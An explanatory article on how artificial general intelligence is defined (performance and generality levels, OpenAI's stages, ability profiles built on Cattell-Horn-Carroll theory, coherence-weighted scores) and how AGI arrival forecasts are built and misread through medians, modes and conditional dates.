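# How experts define artificial general intelligence and forecast its arrival

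## Narrow AI, general AI and what a forecast is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that handles a wide range of mental tasks at roughly human level or above. The term exists because for decades people could build only narrow AI, which performs one task or a small family of tasks. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, gives examples such as recognizing zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam. A narrow system can be extremely good at its task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

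Experts disagree about how wide a range of tasks a system must handle, and how well, to count as AGI. They also disagree about when such a system will exist, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse. Some forecasters expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, while the median answer from a large expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 was 2050. The two groups may have been forecasting different events, so the 23-year gap may not be entirely a disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

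### Generality and performance

The level of a system's intelligence and its generality are separate dimensions. Musser shows this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) by contrasting a pocket calculator with the first chatbots built on large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text). A calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person but cannot write a sentence. The chatbots could summarize a contract, translate a letter or discuss a novel, though often badly, and they made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

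The usual definitions of performance and generality come from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Morris and colleagues classify the calculator as "No AI", so the calculator is only an illustration here. Their example of a superhuman narrow system is the chess program Stockfish. A system that was both general and superhuman would be a superintelligence.

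Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that a language model can be general even though it is trained on one task, because predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He and Peter Norvig concluded from this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, despite their flaws. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough without reliability, because a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong has not yet covered mathematics.

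If generality means the range of tasks a system can do above some threshold of performance, that range shrinks as the threshold rises. Morris and colleagues judged that in September 2023 the best language models matched a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, and did about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at most other tasks. The same models were therefore general by a low standard but fairly narrow by a higher one. Performance and generality are distinct, but nobody can state how general a system is without first choosing a level of performance.

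Generality also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it in several steps in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that Morris and colleagues allow only two values, narrow and general. The complaint has some force, because a two-value scale can group very different systems together. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reserves "AGI" for a system that can do any cognitive task a human can, and so classes all of today's generative AI as narrow. Under that definition, a chatbot that writes code in forty languages and a spam filter are both narrow.

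### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. Because the definition compares these systems with the brain, Morris and colleagues read it as partly a claim about how the machine works inside. But Gubrud goes on to write that the systems need not be modeled on the brain or be conscious, and that what matters is that they can replace people in jobs such as running a factory or planning a battle.

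Hardly anyone picked up Gubrud's phrase. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people because, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He and Pennachin disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that existing systems were weak and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether computers have minds.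 Goertzel also had doubts about the new term, because no real system will ever be totally general.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, as saying that the label "artificial general intelligence" was "a pejorative" that split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else. The term spread anyway through online forums and a conference series that Goertzel started. By 2011, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of AI, were endorsing it as the emerging term of art.

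Since then, the term has come to mean a higher level of ability. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. Some texts equate the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, opens its definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and describes an intellect far beyond human ability in every relevant domain. The shift is understandable, since Gubrud had already argued that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not tire, would have immediate access to databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. People who expect machines to pass quickly through the human level have little reason to use separate terms. Forecasters do need both, because superintelligence is harder to achieve and cannot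 arrive before human-level AI.

People also apply the term to less capable systems. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived or that they personally thought it had. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had given a definition or a test. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. From a distance, people could point at it and be understood, but today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

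### What a forecast consists of

A forecast of AGI consists of an event, a resolution criterion (the rule that decides whether the event has happened) and a probability for each date. "AGI by 2030" includes a date but no probability or resolution criterion, and "AGI" is too vague to specify the event.

Barnett (2020) gives a fuller example in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter forecasts. A copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market, uses the same criteria. They require a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges actively try to tell the machine from a person. The title also requires public announcement, so a system that a company kept secret would not count.

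Such details can change the forecast date by years. In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate for this question was October 2033, while the estimate for a companion question about the first "weakly general" system was August 2027. The six-year gap comes from the word "weakly" and the criteria behind it, and it is larger than the gap in many public disagreements about the pace of AI.

In early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate for the main question was 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The forecast is less precise than the exact day suggests. In early 2025, when the estimate was also April 2030, forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before October 2026 and a 25% chance of one after April 2038, including 1.7% after 2199. October 2026 has passed and the question is still open, but this is only weak evidence against the early 2025 forecast, which gave a 75% chance of that outcome.

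### Median, most likely year and conditional forecast

One forecast can yield several dates. Suppose someone writing at the end of 2026 gives the following made-up probabilities for a well-defined version of AGI.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 9% | 42% |
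| 2031 | 6% | 48% |
| 2032 | 5% | 53% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 68% |
| 2041–2100 | 12% | 80% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | |

The single most likely year, called the mode, is 2028, though the forecaster still thinks there is an 86% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Here it is 2032, when the running total of probability passes 50%. The median is four years later than the mode because there are many late years, each improbable, that together make the median later. Forecasts of AGI usually have this long tail, because AGI cannot arrive in the past and might be very far off.

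A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens. If the forecaster assumes that AGI arrives by 2100 at all, the last row drops out and the rest has to be scaled up to fill the gap:

P(arrival by year *t*, given arrival by 2100) = P(arrival by year *t*) / P(arrival by 2100)

For 2029 this gives 33/80, or about 41%, and for 2030 it gives 42/80, or about 53%. The conditional median is therefore 2030. One person with one set of beliefs can truthfully report 2028, 2030 or 2032, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which kind it is. (The average date, which might look like a neutral choice, does not exist here, because "never" has no date to average.)

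A group's median is the middle of its members' answers. If three people answer 2028, 2032 and 2090, the median is 2032, and it would still be 2032 if the third person had said 2035. The median therefore doesn't show how far apart the answers are or how unsure each person is.

Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027* is a scenario that a small team published in April 2025, describing in detail how AI might take over AI research and then quickly surpass human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, explained at the time that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, though his median had already moved to 2028, and that other members had later medians. Another author, Eli Lifland, similarly said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nearly everyone on the team saw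 2027 as the modal year or close to it.

When the AI Futures Project released a new model and new dates, several newspapers reported a delay. The team's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objects that some of them compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look a year longer. The team has since moved its expectations earlier again.

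A simple remedy is to report more than one point. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two. Its example, a summary of one expert survey, gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A planner learns far more from those two figures than from a median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord goes further and argues that while experts continue to disagree, most people should hold a distribution wide enough to take both early and late dates seriously. The invented forecaster above comes close to this, with a distribution whose middle half runs from 2029 until well into the second half of the century.

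### Four kinds of definition, and an order of work

All this arithmetic presupposes an event, and with AGI the event is the hard part. Most definitions belong to one of four families.

- **Levels.** These definitions grade systems by performance and breadth, as Morris and colleagues do, and so offer several thresholds where others have one, a feature that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats as the mark of the family.
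- **Mental abilities.** These compare a system with people faculty by faculty; Burnell and colleagues use ten faculties, among them memory, attention and social cognition.
- **Learning.** These ask how efficiently a system acquires new skills, on the ground, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces to the AI researcher François Chollet, that enough training data can buy skill at a task without any general ability to reason.
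- **Work.** These look at the jobs a system could do, as in OpenAI's charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The choice among these definitions can matter because AI has progressed unevenly. Systems are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so years may pass between meeting one definition and meeting the next. The choice would matter little if AI improved evenly. Toner gives the example of a machine that rises from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, and meets every definition at about the same time.

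Making or judging a forecast works best in a fixed order. The first step is to define AGI, and the second is to check whether any existing system already meets that definition, because if one does, there is nothing left to forecast. The third is to choose a forecasting method and put a probability on each date. The fourth is to consider arguments that the method is unsound or that the date matters less than it seems. The last is to compare the forecast with other people's, since two dates can conflict only if they are dates for the same thing.

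## Defining general AI by levels of performance and breadth

Defining AGI by levels replaces a single threshold with a scale. Morris and colleagues published the best-known scale in 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. They started from nine existing definitions, the oldest of which was the Turing test, from 1950. One of the newest came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. They used the strengths and weaknesses of these definitions to develop six principles that any definition of AGI should meet.

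### Six principles

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a definition that required consciousness.
2. It should cover both generality and performance, since breadth without reliability does not count.
3. It should require mental tasks but not physical ones. Robotics lagged behind other AI, and Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as a welcome addition to generality. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use.
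4. It should count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. Laws, ethical worries or public resistance might keep a capable system out of use, and those are not facts about its ability.
5. Its tests should resemble things people value in real life, including social and artistic things. Tests that are easy to score automatically may miss the skills people care about.
6. It should describe a path with several stages. The model here is the standard set of levels for self-driving cars, which gave regulators and engineers a common way to discuss progress.

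### The levels

Performance has five levels above "No AI", and generality has two values, narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator, compiler | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
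| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None at the time of writing |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (predicts protein shapes), Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

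The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate, and some look odd. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but is placed a level below Stockfish. Level 4 was named "Virtuoso" in the 2023 version of the paper.

The chatbots of 2023 were at level 1, "Emerging AGI", because they reached the Competent level on only a few tasks. The 2025 revision keeps that placement and its September 2023 date, so the placement does not show where the systems of late 2026 stand.

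The fourth and fifth principles are in tension. The fourth judges a system by its potential, yet Morris and colleagues also want benchmarks to approximate the performance people get in practice. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can. But they think it may be only Competent in ordinary use, because most users do not know how to write prompts that bring out its best work. A forecaster has to choose between potential and ordinary use, and ordinary use will usually give the later date.

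### Autonomy as a separate scale

A capable system does not have to act alone, so Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how a person and an AI divide the work. The last column below shows the kind of system they think would probably make each arrangement workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | |
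| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training at chess with a program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
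| 5. Agent | The AI works on its own | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

On this account, greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy, but people don't have to use it. For example, learner drivers will still need manually driven cars even when cars can drive themselves everywhere. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes autonomy even less dependent on capability by treating it as a design decision. In its running example, developers could set up a single agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, to handle the same request at any of five levels of autonomy.

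A forecast for Expert AGI therefore does not predict when AI will run a laboratory unsupervised, because that also depends on what developers, customers and regulators allow.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its staff a different ladder on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages from a document that Bloomberg reproduced, and PYMNTS gives some of the fuller wording:

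1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at stage 1 and "on the cusp" of stage 2. According to Quartz, executives had drawn up the stages and could still change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

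Both scales have five levels, but OpenAI ranks kinds of activity, whereas DeepMind ranks skill relative to people. Among OpenAI's stages, only the second includes a comparison with humans. The third sets no standard for how well an agent must act, so an agent that works for three days and books the wrong flights could be at stage 3 but only at DeepMind's level 1. A system that beats 99% of skilled adults at nearly every mental task would be at DeepMind's level 4, but if its makers only let it answer questions, someone applying OpenAI's wording might leave it at stage 2.

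AI may also reach OpenAI's stages out of order. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, but it was already helping biologists in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI presumably meant the stages for general-purpose systems, which would exclude AlphaFold, but the example still shows that a machine can help with discovery without first mastering conversation.

It is also unclear which of OpenAI's five stages counts as AGI, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. None of them matches the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns most economically valuable work. Stage 5 requires AI to do the work of a whole organization, which no single person can do, so the charter's threshold may be below it.

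### A worked example

A hypothetical system might be at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in mathematics, the 60th in office work and the 20th in learning new skills over several weeks. DeepMind's scale is easy to apply to each area separately. The system would be Exceptional at mathematics, Competent at office work and Emerging at learning, provided it learns at least as well as an unskilled person.

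Its overall level is harder to settle, because Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum performance it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. Let S(p) be the share of tasks on which the system is at or above percentile p, and let q be the share that counts as "most". From level 2 up, the system's level is the highest one whose percentile satisfies

S(p) ≥ q

and if no level does, the system is Emerging. Morris and colleagues do not fix q. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open which tasks belong in the benchmark, and that choice determines S(p).

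The table below applies the rule to four invented benchmarks of 100 tasks each. It assumes that the system is equally good at every task within an area.

| Mathematics / office / learning tasks | "Most" means more than half | "Most" means at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 34 | Competent | Emerging |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | Exceptional | Emerging |
| 10 / 85 / 5 | Competent | Competent |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | Emerging | Emerging |

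The same system gets three different ratings. If the benchmark is mostly mathematics, the system rates as Exceptional under a simple-majority rule. Such a benchmark is a realistic danger because mathematics is easy to score automatically. Under the 90% rule, the system rates as Competent only if very little of the benchmark tests learning.

Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks should be compulsory. The obvious candidate is learning new skills, which they include in their description of a general system and call essential to generality. If learning is compulsory, the invented system is at level 1 on every benchmark in the table. This reading is probably closest to their intent.

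Later work from DeepMind takes a similar approach. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's level as the floor of its general capability, with particular abilities spiking above it. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the original levels paper, is stricter. In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (Google DeepMind, 2025), he says that an AI falls short of even "minimal AGI" if it fails any of a large suite of mental tasks that people can typically do. He names learning over an extended period as one of the things AI systems did badly at the time.

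### Who the system is compared with

The comparison group can change a rating as much as the choice of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a fraction *s* of adults has a certain skill, and everyone without it does worse than everyone with it. A system that beats a fraction *p* of the skilled adults then beats this fraction of all adults:

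1 − s(1 − p)

If one adult in ten can program, a system at the median among programmers (*p* = 0.5) beats 95% of adults. It is Competent compared with programmers, but would be Expert if the percentiles referred to the whole adult population.

DeepMind researchers use different groups of people as the benchmark for AI. The levels paper compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, whose ability profiles the next section covers, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

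In practice, an evaluation can compare a model with a different group of people on each test. To illustrate their method, Morris, Altman and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. On the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, which put it at about the 16th percentile. Only the mathematics group consisted of specialists. Against the general public, the model would have ranked higher in mathematics, and the gap between its two abilities would have been wider.

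The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the same puzzles, about half a standard deviation above the human average. A weakness that keeps a system at a low level can disappear within one generation of models, so forecasters should be careful about assuming that today's weaknesses will last.

### Effects that arrive before their level

DeepMind's levels, unlike OpenAI's stages, cannot arrive out of order, because any system that reaches the 90th percentile has also reached the 50th. But the social effects expected at a level can come before it. Morris and colleagues linked mass job displacement to Expert AGI and expected the most extreme risks mainly at the Exceptional level and above. Morris, Altman and colleagues now think that systems might replace workers in some sectors before Expert AGI, if their floor is roughly Competent and their strongest skills match the work. They doubt that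 a system with an Emerging floor would have as much effect, because even brilliant mathematical reasoning is of limited use without a minimum of memory and planning.

Someone who mainly cares about jobs should therefore forecast AI's effects on jobs directly, because even a correct date for Expert AGI could fall after those effects have begun.

### A benchmark that has to keep changing

The most serious practical objection to the levels is that there is no agreed test for them. Morris and colleagues did not propose one because they thought the job was too complex and needed people from many organizations and disciplines. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues judged that existing benchmarks were still not enough to measure mental abilities reliably. Few tests covered attention, learning or social cognition, and many of the good ones were public, so their answers might have been in the models'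 training data.

Morris and colleagues argue that no fixed list of tasks could be enough, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence can do. They want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for inventing and agreeing on new tasks. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. If the system keeps passing most of the benchmark, including the new tasks, people can treat it as having reached the level, because any undiscovered failures are probably too unusual to matter.

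Legg describes a more concrete version in the Google DeepMind interview. After a system passes the standard suite, a team of people gets a month or two to look for a typical human mental task that it fails, and may inspect its inner workings. If they find none, he would call the system minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

This is a reasonable way to test a system, but it is hard to base a forecast on. Someone who gives Competent AGI a 50% chance by 2030 is predicting the result of a test whose tasks other people have yet to choose, and those people may have a stake in the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a company's criterion is less suitable as a public standard if the company profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the criterion false. A forecaster can reduce the problem by specifying now who may add tasks, how long they have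 to search for them, and what share the system must pass, even though the tasks themselves will change.

### One date becomes a series

Morris and colleagues place other people's definitions on their scale. The definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used corresponds to Emerging AGI (level 1), which chatbots had reached by 2023. Definitions by Legg, Suleyman and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan fit best at Competent (level 2), and the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional (level 4). Forecasts of "AGI" can therefore refer to different levels, including one that has already been reached. Legg often finds that people who give dates very different from his are using a different definition, and sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen.

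In December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expected full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which suggests 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and great symphonies. The final stage is superintelligence, but Legg admits that every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems, which makes any date for it hard to check.

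A series also has to be consistent. If the tasks and the meaning of "most" stay the same, then for any year *t*

P(Competent by *t*) ≥ P(Expert by *t*) ≥ P(Exceptional by *t*) ≥ P(superintelligence by *t*)

because a system that reaches a higher level has met the requirements of all the lower ones. A forecaster who gives Competent AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and superintelligence 45% has made a mistake, whatever the evidence. The rule does not work across different ladders. OpenAI's innovators and DeepMind's Expert AGI have different requirements, so either could come first.

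Forecasters can agree on when one level of AGI will arrive but disagree on how soon the next will follow. Two forecasters could both give 2030 as their median for Competent AGI. One, who expects AI to speed up AI research, might put Exceptional AGI a year later, while the other, who thinks each level will need new ideas, might put it twenty years later. Asking them only for "the AGI date" would hide this disagreement.

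## Defining general AI by a profile of mental abilities

Another way to define AGI is to list people's mental abilities, test a machine on each one, and require it to do well on all of them. The results form a profile that shows what the system is bad at, which a single level does not. AI systems have so far had very uneven profiles, which researchers often call "jagged".

The best-known definition of this kind is in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), where Hendrycks, Song and colleagues describe AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility here roughly means generality, and proficiency means performance. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of it; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the definition. They leave out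 physical skills and compare a system with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all experts.

### Where the list of abilities comes from

The list is adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why people who score well on one test tend to score well on others.

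Researchers give a large group of people many short tests and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Vocabulary scores, for example, might go with history scores more closely than with scores on mazes. The simplest model says that each score has two parts:

score on a test = loading × underlying ability + a part specific to that test

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the ability. If scores are standardized and two tests share only one ability, their correlation is the product of their loadings on that ability. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a history test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to the loadings, adding abilities until little correlation remains to explain. They then name each ability after the tests that depend on it most, which takes some judgment.

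The abilities also correlate with each other, so researchers can repeat the analysis one layer up. The resulting theory has three layers: dozens of narrow abilities (such as associative memory), a smaller number of broad ones (such as reasoning and processing speed), and general intelligence at the top. Since around 2000, almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one have followed this design.

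### Ten domains and their tests

Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten broad domains, each worth 10 points, and count a total of 100% as AGI. The table shows one task from each domain and the points they gave to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
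| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film watched last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
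| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper scored GPT-5 at 58%. The extra point comes from working memory, where a summary listed 5 points although the detailed scores add up to 4.

Most domains have several parts with their own pass marks. A system gets both science points if it earns the top mark in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit. It gets all 3 writing points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 for its essay on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. For memory storage, a tester tells the system something and asks about it later, perhaps the next day.

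The definition has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and testers should rephrase questions in case the developer trained the system on the originals. This makes the definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but two testers can reach different total scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and let readers decide whether a tester's judgment is reasonable.

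The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, and many college graduates would presumably fall short of it. The top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or above among test takers, who are already a select group. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, which is more than having a college degree.

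### What changed between the two models

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all, and another thirteen came from reasoning and mathematics. Scores in three domains did not change. Both models often invented facts. Both could read, write and do simple sums quickly, but GPT-4 could not do the speed tests that involve images, sound or a mouse, and GPT-5 was slow at them. Neither could carry what it learned in one conversation into the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

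These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model had an official score. The reasoning score is probably the most outdated. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, a version of GPT-5 solved about 18%, while the best entry in a contest that ended in December 2026 solved 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would score 100% within a year, but their published scores cannot show whether they were right.

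### Averages that penalize weak domains

GPT-5's 57% is an ordinary average of its ten domain scores. Converted to percentages, they are

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that mental abilities depend on each other, so brilliant mathematics cannot make up for having no memory. His alternative uses a family of averages called generalized means. For domain scores s₁ to s₁₀,

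M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strong domain can compensate for a weak one. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0, taken as a limit, it gives the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak domains even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

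A system that scores 50 in each of two domains gets 50 whatever p is. A system that scores 90 in one and 10 in the other also has an ordinary average of 50, but its geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean is 18.

Fourati applied the formula to the first version of the scores, in which GPT-5 has 50% for working memory:

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
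| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

The coherence score in the last row is the average height of the curve M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1. Fourati chose this range as a compromise between the lowest score, which ignores all progress outside the weakest domain, and the ordinary average, which can hide a complete failure.

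The 24% coherence score depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0%, because the scores are multiplied together. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny number. The published geometric mean of 16% follows if that number is a millionth of a full score. The other nine scores, written as fractions, multiply to about 0.0091, and the tenth root of 0.0091 × 0.000001 is about 0.16. Nobody measured GPT-5's memory finely enough to choose between this floor and one of 1%, which would raise the geometric mean to 39% and the coherence score to about 36%.

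The coherence score can also jump when a single ability improves. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage, one of the ten abilities. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 56%. A forecaster who extended a trend in coherence scores could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

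As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different quantities. But Fourati is right that an average can hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

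Fourati also applied the method to four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, using 17 benchmarks. Models with similar ordinary averages differed more in coherence. These results can't be used to update the 24% figure because the benchmarks don't cover the same abilities as the ten domains.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own list of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

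- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking)

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Hendrycks and colleagues also start from research on human abilities, but their list is different. They give speed a tenth of the total, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across knowledge, vision and reasoning, and have no separate domain for metacognition.

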